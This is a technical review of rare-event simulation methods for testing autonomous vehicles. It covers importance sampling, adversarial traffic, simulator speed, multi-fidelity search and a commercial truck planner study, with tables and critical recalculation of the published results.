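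Importance sampling helped more with crashes, as the formula predicts for rarer events. If a simulated lane change covered about the same distance in those tests, importance sampling reduced the number of runs roughly 70-fold.

### Learned drivers on a simulated highway

A whole traffic scene has hundreds of variables, compared with three for a cut-in. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) placed a driving policy among five other cars on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a California highway. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers drove the other cars. The adversary chose these cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, along with 404 network weights that determined how they drove, but did not control them step by step.

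The researchers let the average of each of those 404 numbers shift by at most 0.01 in the sampling distribution, partly because the importance weights become numerically unstable with so many variables. Even so, the adversary learned to box in the tested vehicle and made the cars behind it 20% faster.

They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, regardless of who was to blame. They considered a rule for assigning fault unnecessary when each accident has a probability. The table shows their results, with standard errors, for a policy that used lidar. The 1.3 million random runs serve as the reference.

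| Threshold (seconds) | Reference, per million runs | 100,000 random runs | 100,000 runs with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the two lowest thresholds, importance sampling was as precise as random sampling with 2.5 and 4.4 times as many runs. At the highest threshold, it was no more precise than random sampling. At 0.19 seconds, its estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the reference. An underestimate would be expected if the sampling distribution underrepresented some kinds of danger, but chance could also explain it.

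The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the sampling distribution. With that many extra runs, plain random simulation would have had a smaller standard error than the method at every threshold. The method did better with a second policy, which drove from camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. Learning took only 20,000 runs for that policy, and at three of four thresholds the 50,000 test runs gave an estimate as precise as 4 to 8 times as many random runs would have.

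O'Kelly and colleagues report a gain of 2 to 20 times over random simulation. Their larger figure, 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, also includes the simulator's speed.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

A tester can also approach rare failures in stages, as in the cross-entropy method, and estimate a larger probability at each. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, do this with a series of distributions that lead from ordinary runs to failures. With $\rho(x)$ again the smallest distance between the vehicles and $r_{\text{fail}}$ the distance that counts as a failure, stage $k$ gives each run the value

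$$h_k(x) = p(x)\, e^{-\beta_k \max(\rho(x) - r_{\text{fail}},\, 0)}$$

At the start $\beta_0$ is zero, so $h_0$ is the disturbance model. As $\beta_k$ grows, runs that stay far from a failure lose almost all their value, while failures keep theirs. Let $Z_k$ be the sum of $h_k$ over all possible runs. The method works as follows:

1. It draws and simulates runs from the disturbance model.
2. It raises $\beta$ a little and copies the runs that now have more value.
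3. It varies the copies in small steps, using the direction in which the distance to a failure shrinks fastest.
4. It estimates the ratio $Z_k / Z_{k-1}$ from the old and new runs, and returns to step 2 until a fixed share of the runs fail.
5. It multiplies all the ratios by the share of the final runs that fail.

If there are five ratios of 0.1 and 20% of the final runs fail, the failure probability is two in a million. The ratio in step 4 uses runs from both sides:

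$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\!\left[\sqrt{h_k/h_{k-1}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_k\!\left[\sqrt{h_{k-1}/h_k}\right]}$$

This formula is the "bridge" in the method's name. It is accurate when the two distributions overlap. To increase the overlap, the researchers train a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a bell curve through reversible steps.

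The tests used simple control problems rather than road traffic. The table gives the typical error of each estimate relative to the true failure rate, calculated from the reported mean-square errors. Every method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. Multilevel splitting is an older staged method that uses hard cut-offs.

| System | Failures per million runs | Random simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
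|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, first driver | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second driver | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The two racing drivers had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the first failed more than twice as often, which a developer who compared only the averages would have missed.

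The errors of 35% and 48% are still large. The method also requires information on how the outcome changes with each disturbance, which a black-box simulator does not normally provide. For the racing game, the researchers fitted a simpler model to the simulation results and used that model instead. In a test problem, the staged methods beat random simulation only for failures rarer than about one in a thousand.

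### Changing only the moments that matter

Feng and colleagues handled the many variables of real traffic by leaving most of them unchanged. In their *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, other cars drive as recorded drivers do almost all the time, and the adversary intervenes only when one of them has a realistic chance of causing an accident.

At each one-second step, the method calculates a score called criticality for every manoeuvre $u$ that a nearby car could make in the current state $s$:

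$$V(u \mid s) = p(u \mid s) \times P(\text{accident} \mid s, u)$$

A manoeuvre's score is the product of two factors. The first is how often recorded drivers make that manoeuvre in a given state, and the second is the chance that it leads to an accident. That chance can't be calculated directly for a black-box policy, so the adversary estimates it with a surrogate, here a standard model of how cars follow each other and change lanes. The score is zero if recorded drivers never make the manoeuvre or if it is harmless.

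If any car has a total score above a threshold, the adversary takes control of the one with the highest total for that step. It draws that car's manoeuvre from

$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, p(u \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u \mid s)}{\sum_{u'} V(u' \mid s)}$$

For example, suppose a car in the next lane cuts in 1% of the time and stays in its lane the other 99%, and only cutting in is dangerous. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the adversary makes the car cut in 50.5% of the time. If the car cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. If it stays in its lane, the weight is multiplied by 0.99/0.495, which is 2. All other cars and moments have a weight of 1, so they don't change the product.

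The adversary changed about 6 manoeuvres per mile out of more than 350, or 1.5% to 1.7%. Changing so few keeps the weights manageable, but the cap of $1/\varepsilon$ applies to each altered moment, so the total weight is less tightly limited than for a single draw. Ten altered moments with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ could produce a weight of up to 1,024.

The researchers tested two driving policies until the margin of error was 30% with 90% confidence.

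| | Rule-based policy | Policy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per accident | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Tests needed in ordinary simulated traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed with the adversary | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | About 500 times | About 6,000 times |

These reductions are measured against random simulation of the same traffic, so they are more meaningful than the ratios in miles for lane changes. After weighting, the rates for five types of accident also agreed with ordinary simulation to within the margin of error. This is a stronger check than agreement on the total, where errors in different types could cancel out.

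The size of the reduction is less certain. In a separate experiment with three values of $\varepsilon$, each repeated ten times, the second policy needed an average of 2,270 to 9,400 tests. That would be a reduction by a factor of about 15,000 to 62,000, well above the 6,000 in the table. Part of the spread may come from stopping each series once its estimated margin of error reached 30%, since that estimate is too low until the heavily weighted failures have appeared.

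A poor surrogate slows the method but does not bias the result, because $\varepsilon$ keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. If the surrogate predicts that a manoeuvre is harmless but the real policy crashes, the crash still occurs in the tests, but rarely and with a large weight.

### Dense reinforcement learning and a real car

Calculating the chance of an accident from a surrogate becomes harder as traffic gets more complex. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to choose the dangerous manoeuvres instead.

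Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because crashes are rare. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and only three affect whether the car crashes. The algorithm uses the outcome to adjust the network's choices at all 1,000 steps, so 997 of the adjustments are noise. Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps that are not critical to safety and joins the rest together, so the network learns from only those three steps.

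Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, describes the discarded data as the long stretches in which drivers and pedestrians behave responsibly and predictably. Training keeps the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. Discarding data need not bias the failure rate, because it affects only what the network learns from. The tests still include the quiet stretches, with ordinary behaviour and a weight of 1. If the rule for selecting critical moments leaves out a danger, the network never learns to produce it.

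Feng, Sun and colleagues report that testing with the trained traffic was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing with naturalistic traffic. As in the 2021 study, this figure compares two ways of testing in simulated traffic and excludes any gain from running the simulator faster than real time.

The tests also included a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, which drove on a highway track and an urban track while a computer added simulated traffic around it. A photograph from Michigan Engineering (2023) shows a person in the driver's seat. A collision with a simulated car harms nobody, and the test includes the real steering, brakes and delays. But simulated cars reflect no light, so cameras and lidar cannot detect them. The computer has to pass their positions to the driving software, which leaves much of the perception system untested.

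Reducing the number of tests matters most on a track, where tests cannot run faster than real time. The 23,200 tests that the second policy needed in 2021 amount to nearly 5,800 miles of driving. Without the adversary, the same tests would have taken 35 million miles.

### Sampling distributions since 2024

Later researchers have looked for sampling distributions that can take more complicated shapes. The diffusion models in the intersection study can do this, but they don't directly give the probability $q(x)$ of a sequence they generate, so a tester can't easily calculate its weight. The steps of a normalizing flow are reversible, so a tester can calculate $q(x)$ directly.

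Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) used such flows in *Flow to Rare Events* to test a vehicle that follows another car. The lead car's manoeuvres vary continuously, whereas the 2021 highway study allowed only 33 options. To avoid collecting crashes first, the method multiplies the natural distribution by $e^{-\text{TTC}}$, where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. A situation one second from a collision then keeps 37% of its original value, and one five seconds away keeps 0.7%.

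They report needing 86.1% fewer tests than with natural sampling, or about one-seventh as many. The formulas don't make clear how much of this reduction comes from the manoeuvres. As printed, the factor depends only on the current situation, so it cancels out of the probability of each manoeuvre and would make only the starting situations more dangerous.

In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues try to correct the surrogate during testing. If the tester can do many runs, they retrain the surrogate network on the results so far. Otherwise, they only adjust how much each of several surrogates counts. They mainly aim to find failures rather than measure their rate, but their sampling rule has the same form as the one in the 2021 highway study, so a tester can calculate weights for it.

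Those weights depend heavily on the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate marks one natural situation in 1,000 as dangerous, and 20% of the tests come from the natural distribution. A failure in a marked situation has a weight of 0.00125, and one in an unmarked situation has a weight of 5. One failure that the surrogate missed therefore counts as much in the estimated failure rate as 4,000 that it predicted.

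### Errors in the traffic model

Importance sampling recovers the failure rate under the disturbance model. When the disturbances are the actions of other road users, this is a model of traffic. If the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the wrong rate, and more runs reduce its variance without correcting the error.

Such errors are larger when failures are rarer. Suppose a vehicle crashes whenever the danger of a cut-in exceeds some limit, and the danger follows the exponential curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted to the inverse of the time to collision. If the true crash rate is one in a million, the limit is 13.8 times the average danger. A model whose average is 10% too low then gives a crash rate of 0.22 in a million, too low by a factor of 4.6. The error bar would not account for this error, because it covers only sampling randomness.

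The choice of curve can matter even more. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential curve and a Pareto curve, which allows more extreme values, fitted their data almost equally well, and chose the exponential for simplicity. For example, a Pareto curve with the same average and a shape parameter of 0.1 differs from the exponential by less than three percentage points in the share of cut-ins above any given danger level. But at the limit in this example, the Pareto curve gives a crash rate about 90 times higher.

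More data would help to choose between the curves, but the relevant cases are scarce. Zhao and colleagues' results imply about 7 crashes per million lane changes. Their model is based on about 174,000 recorded lane changes in which the gap was closing, so only about one of those would have been dangerous enough to make the tested vehicle crash. The estimated rate therefore depends mostly on how the fitted curve continues beyond the data.

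A simulator can closely match ordinary traffic and still give the wrong accident rate. Feng and colleagues compared speeds and gaps in 20,000 kilometres (about 12,400 miles) of their simulated traffic with recorded driving and found them very similar. But the better of their two policies had an accident only once every 1.54 million miles. They also assumed that all drivers choose their manoeuvres independently at each step, and they used only highway data from dry days. Drivers reacting to each other, or a wet road, could change the accident rate without much effect on the average gap.

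Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the model and reality could make people overconfident in a system. In one of their experiments, a small gap was enough to cause failures. Other researchers had proved that a neural network could always drive the weak car up its hill from a standing start, but when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, it failed in 16 of a million runs.

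O'Kelly and colleagues point out that when the traffic model is inaccurate, their method can still find dangerous situations efficiently, but the probabilities it assigns to them are unreliable.

A tester can at least measure how sensitive the failure rate is to the traffic model. Whether a sequence of disturbances causes a crash does not depend on how likely that sequence is, so the tester can keep the old runs and recalculate their weights with a different $p(x)$. Trying several traffic models that fit the data equally well gives a range of failure rates without new simulation. This works only if the original sampling distribution produced enough of the disturbances that the new model makes more common. Otherwise a few runs receive very large weights, and the new estimate is as unreliable as the earlier one from 900 runs.

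## What makes this testing faster than real time?

In the 2021 highway study, Feng and colleagues' adversary reduced the number of tests by factors of about 500 and 6,000, but the time saved also depends on how long each test takes. The computing time for a series of simulated tests is

$$T = \frac{N \times L}{f \times m}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $L$ is the average length of a run in seconds of simulated driving, and $m$ is the number of simulations running in parallel. The *real-time factor* $f$ is the number of seconds of driving that each simulation produces per second of computing time. An adversary mainly reduces $N$, while better simulators raise $f$ and more computers raise $m$. Published "acceleration" figures often combine these effects.

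### Multiplying the gains and subtracting the training

Suppose a tester needs a million random runs of 20 seconds each and has 50 copies of a simulator, each running at five times real time. A trained adversary gets the same precision from 10,000 runs, but training it takes another 40,000.

| Method | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One real vehicle, driving without a break | 1,000,000 | 231 days |
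| One simulator | 1,000,000 | 46 days |
| 50 simulators | 1,000,000 | 22 hours |
| 50 simulators with the adversary, ignoring training | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| 50 simulators with the adversary, including training | 50,000 | 67 minutes |

Multiplying 5, 50 and 100 gives an acceleration of 25,000. Counting training lowers it to 5,000, most of which does not come from the adversary. The adversary makes testing 20 times faster than random testing on the same 50 simulators.

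Even the 20-fold speedup assumes that training can keep all 50 simulators busy. Random runs are independent, but an adversary learns from one batch before it starts the next. If training could use only ten simulators at a time, the whole test would take 4.7 hours, and it would be less than five times faster than random testing.

Running simulations in parallel also saves time, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. Fifty rented computers finish in a fiftieth of the time one would take, for about the same bill. Reducing the number of runs lowers both the time and the bill.

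*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) reports a simulation speed of 300,000 times real time, but that is the combined total for a million cars. The simulator ran them all at once on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many similar calculations in parallel. Each car advanced 30 steps per second, and each step covered a hundredth of a second of simulated time, so each car ran at only 0.3 times real time. A ten-second manoeuvre would take about 33 seconds to simulate, though all million cars could each finish one in that time.

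### Why positions are faster to simulate than images

An object-level simulator represents traffic as a list of positions, speeds and sizes. With eight numbers per object, a scene with 128 objects needs about 1,000 numbers. One high-definition colour image has 6.2 million, and a simulator that renders images has to work out what each pixel shows and how it is lit. The perception software then has to turn those pixels back into a list of objects.

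According to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), simulators that render full sensor data, such as CARLA, are limited to tens of frames per second. If such a simulator rendered 30 frames per second, a car whose camera takes 20 frames per second would drive at 1.5 times real time.

Simulation speed depends on how realistic the sensor data has to be. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) simulated lidar by tracing rays to plain boxes of equal height, which was about three times faster than its other method, searching a list of nearby objects. But this simulated lidar omits rain, reflections and the gaps under vehicles, so it would be of little use for testing a real detector.

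Newer simulators draw simple images for thousands of scenes at once. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes one that keeps the images on the GPU, where the driving policy can use them without a slow transfer. Users can lower the resolution or the number of cameras to gain speed. *Pictura* (2026) draws vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as coloured blocks. Such images suit policies trained on them, but a production camera system is trained on photographs, so its errors on coloured blocks may be largely unrelated to its errors on the road.

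### Measured speeds

In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) timed an object-level simulator on recorded scenes with up to 128 road users. Each run covered 8 seconds of traffic in 80 steps, so the timings can be converted to real-time factors.

| Hardware | Scenes at once | Computing time | Real-time factor of each scene | Simulated seconds per second, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon processor | 1 | 10 s | 0.8 | 0.8 |
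| Intel Xeon processor | 16 | 140 s | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia V100 GPU | 1 | 0.056 s | 142 | 142 |
| Nvidia V100 GPU | 16 | 0.279 s | 29 | 459 |

Running 16 scenes together on a GPU slowed each one to a fifth of its speed but more than tripled the total simulation speed. Doing the same on a CPU barely increased the total. Eight GPUs processed 44,000 scenes, about 98 hours of traffic, in under two minutes.

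The controlled vehicle repeated its recorded movements in these runs, so the times don't include running a driving policy. With 16 scenes, checking for collisions and other violations took over four times as long as moving the objects.

Other simulators report *agent-steps per second*, where one agent-step advances one road user by one time step. These figures are hard to compare because papers differ in which road users they count. Kazemkhani and colleagues reached a peak of 2.3 million including parked cars, but the figure was about 200,000 when they counted only road users that had to move to reach their goal. A scene had 10.8 of these on average, so at ten steps per simulated second, the simulator produced roughly 1,900 seconds of traffic per second of real time. This last figure is more useful to testers because they usually have one tested vehicle per scene.

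| Simulator | Measured by | Hardware | Agent-steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive, all road users | Kazemkhani and colleagues | One GPU | 2.3 million |
| GPUDrive, controlled road users | Kazemkhani and colleagues | One GPU | 200,000 |
| GPUDrive | Wu and colleagues | One server GPU | 22,000 |
| PufferDrive | Wu and colleagues | One server GPU | 745,000 |
| TerraZero | Wu and colleagues | One server GPU | 1.3 million |
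| TerraZero | Wu and colleagues | Eight server GPUs | 2.8 million |

The reported speeds for the same simulator are 2.3 million and 22,000, about a 100-fold difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a more realistic configuration, but they also built TerraZero, which comes out fastest. Adding hardware has limits, since TerraZero's reported speed on eight GPUs was only 2.2 times its speed on one.

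A simulation can be slow because of how its code is written, not just because its physics is complicated. *SceneFactory* (2026) measured an older simulator, MetaDrive, at no more than 1,390 controlled agent-steps per second. The bottleneck was code that handled road users one after another.

Researchers built most of these fast simulators to train driving policies, which takes billions of steps. An adversary could use them too, as long as the policy under test accepts a list of objects as input and runs just as fast.

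### When the driving software sets the pace

Commercial driving software rarely meets that second condition. In their truck study, Warner and colleagues gave the planner object positions instead of images, but 2,000 random runs still took 26 hours and 14 minutes, or about 47 seconds each. The planner generates many long paths, ranks them by a hierarchy of rules, then optimises the best ones for safety and comfort.

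The times don't show how much of the 47 seconds the planner took. If it took 40 seconds, even a simulator that took no time would shorten a run by only 15%. The 47 seconds also isn't a real-time factor, which depends on how many seconds of driving a run covers as well.

The speedup in this study therefore came from needing fewer runs. Random simulation produced no collisions, so by the 3-divided-by-$n$ rule the failure rate was at most 0.15%. At that rate, random testing would take nearly nine hours on average to produce a collision. DiFS, the diffusion-based sampler, produced one about every 32 minutes during training, making it at least 16 times faster.

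A tester could also save time by running the planner on many computers at once. Warner and colleagues paid $1.20 an hour for a cloud computer with a GPU, so their random runs cost about $31. A hundred such computers could have finished the same runs in 16 minutes for much the same price, but would still have found no collisions.

### The backward algorithm

When accurate simulation is slow, a tester can search a cheap simulator first and carry the failures over to the accurate one. A crash from the cheap simulator often doesn't happen in the accurate one, because small differences in braking or sensing add up over a run. The *backward algorithm* uses the cheap crash as a starting point for a new search. Salimans and Chen devised it in 2018 to learn a difficult video game from one demonstration, and Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer adapted it in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation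 using Adaptive Stress Testing*. Their version works as follows:

1. AST finds a crash in the cheap simulator.
2. The tester converts its disturbances for the accurate simulator. For example, if the cheap simulator takes half-second steps and the accurate one takes tenth-second steps, each disturbance is repeated five times.
3. The accurate simulator starts ten steps before the end of this path, and the adversary learns to cause a crash from there.
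4. Once a batch of runs contains a crash, the starting point moves back four steps and training continues.
5. If a set number of batches produces no crash, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the original crash as an artefact of the cheap simulator.
6. Training ends when the adversary can cause a crash from the beginning of the run.

When the adversary starts ten steps before a crash, it has little left to learn. By the time it starts from further back, it has already learned the final steps. It can also depart from the original path and find a crash that is similar but not identical to the original one. The early runs are short, so the algorithm can reject many false crashes before spending much time on them.

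The researchers tested this on the crosswalk with four pairs of simulators. They either trained a new adversary in the accurate simulator or continued training the network from the simulator that needs less compute.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Accurate steps, AST alone | Accurate steps, new network | Accurate steps, network from cheap search | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
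| All values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No tracker | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No lidar-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The method reduced the number of accurate steps by 56% to 95%, but the fast steps also take time. In the tracker test, the best version used 114,750 steps in total, more than twice as many as AST alone, so it saves time only if a fast step takes less than 38% as long as an accurate one. In the lidar test, it would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long.

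When the network trained in the low-fidelity simulator found a crash, it did so faster than a new network. In other trials it found none, but a new network did. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer suspect that the old network no longer varied its disturbances enough. They recommend trying it first and training a new one if it fails.

They also ran the method in Nvidia's DriveSim, an industrial simulator with detailed graphics and vehicle physics. After 265,450 steps in low-fidelity simulation, it found a crash in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps that AST alone needed in two of the simpler tests would take over four and a half days. The driving policy was still the simple one from the crosswalk test, and they did not run AST alone in DriveSim for comparison.

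A search that starts from crashes found in a faster, less accurate simulator can miss failures that occur only in the accurate one. The researchers accept this when the goal is to find likely failures, but warn that it could lead to a serious underestimate of the total failure probability.

### Choosing a simulator for each test

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) choose a simulator for each test. They ran 592 test scenarios in both a faster simulator and a more accurate one, then trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search, a scenario goes to the faster simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and to the more accurate one otherwise. An evolutionary algorithm combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios to produce new ones. The more accurate simulator is then used to check every failure found in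 the faster one.

The search varies 3 to 11 settings of a scenario, such as a pedestrian's speed. Because it has no disturbance model, it looks for any failure rather than the most likely one. Failures include near misses and, in the highway scenario, not reaching the goal.

The table gives averages over six searches. The method called outcome prediction replaces some accurate runs with a model's guess of the result.

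| | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Autoware Mini | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
| Length of search | 3 hours | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Seconds per test, cheap simulator | 16 | 15 | 80 |
| Seconds per test, accurate simulator | 30 | 28 | 320 |
| Failures, cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Failures, accurate simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
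| Failures, outcome prediction | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| Failures, SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, using 31% fewer runs of that simulator. The less accurate simulators were only two to four times faster than the accurate ones, and much slower than Waymax or TerraZero.

Speed explains only part of the result. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the accurate simulator alone and still found 38% more failures. In the highway scenario, it found 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the predictions. Random choice must then have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the accurate simulator alone. Most of the gain there seems to come from mixing two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues credit the predictions. They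 also suggest that each simulator leads the search towards different scenarios, which would fit these numbers.

For emergency braking, SimFusion needed 44 seconds per failure excluding training, or 62 seconds with the 7.4 hours of training runs spread over six searches. With only one search, it would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds for the accurate simulator alone. SimFusion therefore saves time from the second search onwards, provided that the classifier remains valid. It might not if a new version of the driving software changes where the simulators agree.

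The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of those scenarios were passes. The low-fidelity simulators detected only 11% and 25% of the failures that the high-fidelity ones found. (The paper's detailed figures imply that the two agreement rates belong to the opposite systems, so one set of labels is probably swapped.) When the researchers rechecked a sample of scenarios that had been run only in the low-fidelity simulator and had passed, 20% failed in the emergency braking test and 16% in the highway test. A pass in the low-fidelity simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier predicts that the simulators will agree.

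### Forecasting where a crash is close

Most of a simulated drive is uneventful, so a tester can also save time by simulating only the dangerous parts. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi et al., 2025) presents a tool called Foresee that finds these parts in runs without a collision.

1. It records the movements of all road users during a complete run.
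2. It picks out those that came close to the tested vehicle. If one of these did not cross the tested vehicle's path, Foresee slightly changes the tested vehicle's speed and turning and calculates whether the gap would have become dangerously small.
3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts out a short piece of the simulation around each of the riskiest.
4. It reruns each piece several times with a small change, such as a faster type of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

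This shortens the runs ($L$ in the formula) and concentrates them where a small change may be enough to cause a crash. In CARLA, Foresee found 129% more failures than a version that picked the moments at random, and found them 2.5 times faster. It found 38% more failures than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor, and was 1.4 times faster. Foresee can also be used after another search. When applied to the crash-free runs of the test generator DriveFuzz, it raised the number of failures by up to 94%.

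The changes are physically possible in the simulator, but Foresee doesn't calculate how likely they are. The new steering angle can be anything from full left to full right, so some of the crashes may be impossible for any driver to avoid. A shortened run may also behave differently from the original. Foresee restores the positions and directions of the other road users, but a driving policy that starts in the middle of a scene has no memory of what came before. For example, a policy that brakes in the full run after tracking a pedestrian for several seconds might fail to brake in the short one. Replaying each crash from the start of the original run would reveal such cases, but each replay requires a full-length simulation.

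## Do these methods find failures in commercial driving systems, and can they be fixed?

Most of the driving policies in the experiments so far were simple research models. Commercial software fails less often, so its failures are harder to find. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues reported what they describe as the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial driving system, a planner for self-driving trucks. The team was from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a trucking technology company that also supported the work.

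### The truck study

In the test, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At each step, the adversary adds an error to that vehicle's position before the planner receives it. The errors tend to grow with distance. Their typical size is the upper limit that Warner and colleagues assumed for acceptable sensors, not a value measured on a real sensor.

In the same test, the commercial planner had no collisions with random errors, while the Intelligent Driver Model, a research model, collided in 40.1% of runs.

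| | Random simulation | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions in training | none | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Collisions in test runs | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the test collisions | none | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision, test runs only | none | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Computing cost per collision, with training | none | $0.015 | $0.61 |

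DiFS had nine collisions in its 300 test runs, which is 3.0%, so the published 3.1% is slightly off.

### How much better than random testing?

Warner and colleagues emphasise that AST and DiFS found failures in 300 runs each, while 2,000 random runs found none, but both methods had already trained on 1,000 runs. The researchers had also tried 15 combinations of settings for AST, with 300 runs each, and the table leaves out those 4,500 runs. AST's results depend heavily on its settings. With two of the learning rates they tried, it caused collisions in only 3% of runs, compared with 96% at the default.

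Both methods still did clearly better than random testing. DiFS produced 24 collisions during training, even though the first 500 of its 1,000 training runs used ordinary random errors. The size of the advantage is uncertain because random testing gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, 0.15% by the 3-divided-by-$n$ rule. Zhao and colleagues' recordings had a relevant lane change every 7.64 miles. The limit is loose because, if every one of those lane changes were like this cut-in, it would allow a collision every 5,100 miles.

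AST and DiFS do not reduce that limitation. Although the study has "importance sampling" in its title, it does not weight the collisions to estimate a failure rate. The 94.6% and 3.1% therefore measure how well the adversaries work, not how often the truck would crash.

AST's collisions were also much less likely than those of DiFS. This may be partly because AST's collisions came later, since the log-probabilities are summed over every step until the collision. If, for example, both kinds took 500 steps and the DiFS errors were about the size of ordinary noise, AST's errors would have been about twice that size throughout the run.

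The tuning runs suggest a tradeoff between AST's collision rate and the plausibility of the failures it finds. When the researchers lowered the fixed penalty for a run without a collision from 10,000 to 1,000, AST's collision rate fell from 96% to 72%, but the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,124. A developer who wants plausible failures may prefer a search that finds collisions less often.

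### Could the truck have avoided the collisions?

Warner and colleagues divided the nine DiFS collisions by the braking needed to prevent them. For a truck closing on a vehicle at speed $\Delta v$ with a gap $d$, the usual formula for the required deceleration is

$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}$$

The researchers called a collision unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's maximum. They classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures.

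The result depends on when the tester measures the required braking. A truck closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead needs to brake at 1 metre per second squared. If the planner does nothing, the required braking passes 7 metres per second squared when the gap shrinks to about 7 metres. The collision is then unavoidable, but gentle braking four seconds earlier would have prevented it.

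The reported timings suggest this may have happened in the study. On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds about 2.24 seconds before the collision, but the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before it. Some of the four "unavoidable" collisions may therefore be planner failures too, unless the other vehicle cut in at the last moment. A fairer test would start when the other vehicle begins to move over.

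The ten near misses that DiFS produced would be natural starting points for Foresee, the tool that Naziri and Stocco built.

### Sorting failures into groups

A list of several hundred collisions doesn't tell an engineer what to repair. Warner and colleagues therefore looked for common patterns with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which describes long lists of numbers with a few shared patterns. If $x$ is the sequence of errors in one failure, PCA approximates it as

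$$x \approx \mu + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \ldots + z_k v_k$$

where $\mu$ is the average sequence over all failures, each $v$ is a pattern of errors over time, and each $z$ says how strongly the pattern appears in this failure. For example, suppose every failure shifts the other vehicle to the left during the last second, but by different amounts. One pattern and one number per failure would then describe them all.

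The researchers used a standard clustering algorithm to group similar results. They then put each group's typical values back into the formula to get one representative error sequence per group. They call these sequences "eigenfailures".

They applied this to 300 AST failures and found three groups. When they replayed the representative sequences, the truck collided in every scenario they tried. The replays leave out much of the original detail, because the first three patterns account for only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. The truck still collided, which suggests that much of the remaining variation wasn't needed to cause the collisions.

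The patterns also include unnecessary errors introduced by the adversary. A collision required errors that shifted the other vehicle to the left, but AST first shifted it to the right, which only made the sequence less likely. An engineer could find such errors by removing parts of the sequence and replaying the rest to check whether the collision still happens.

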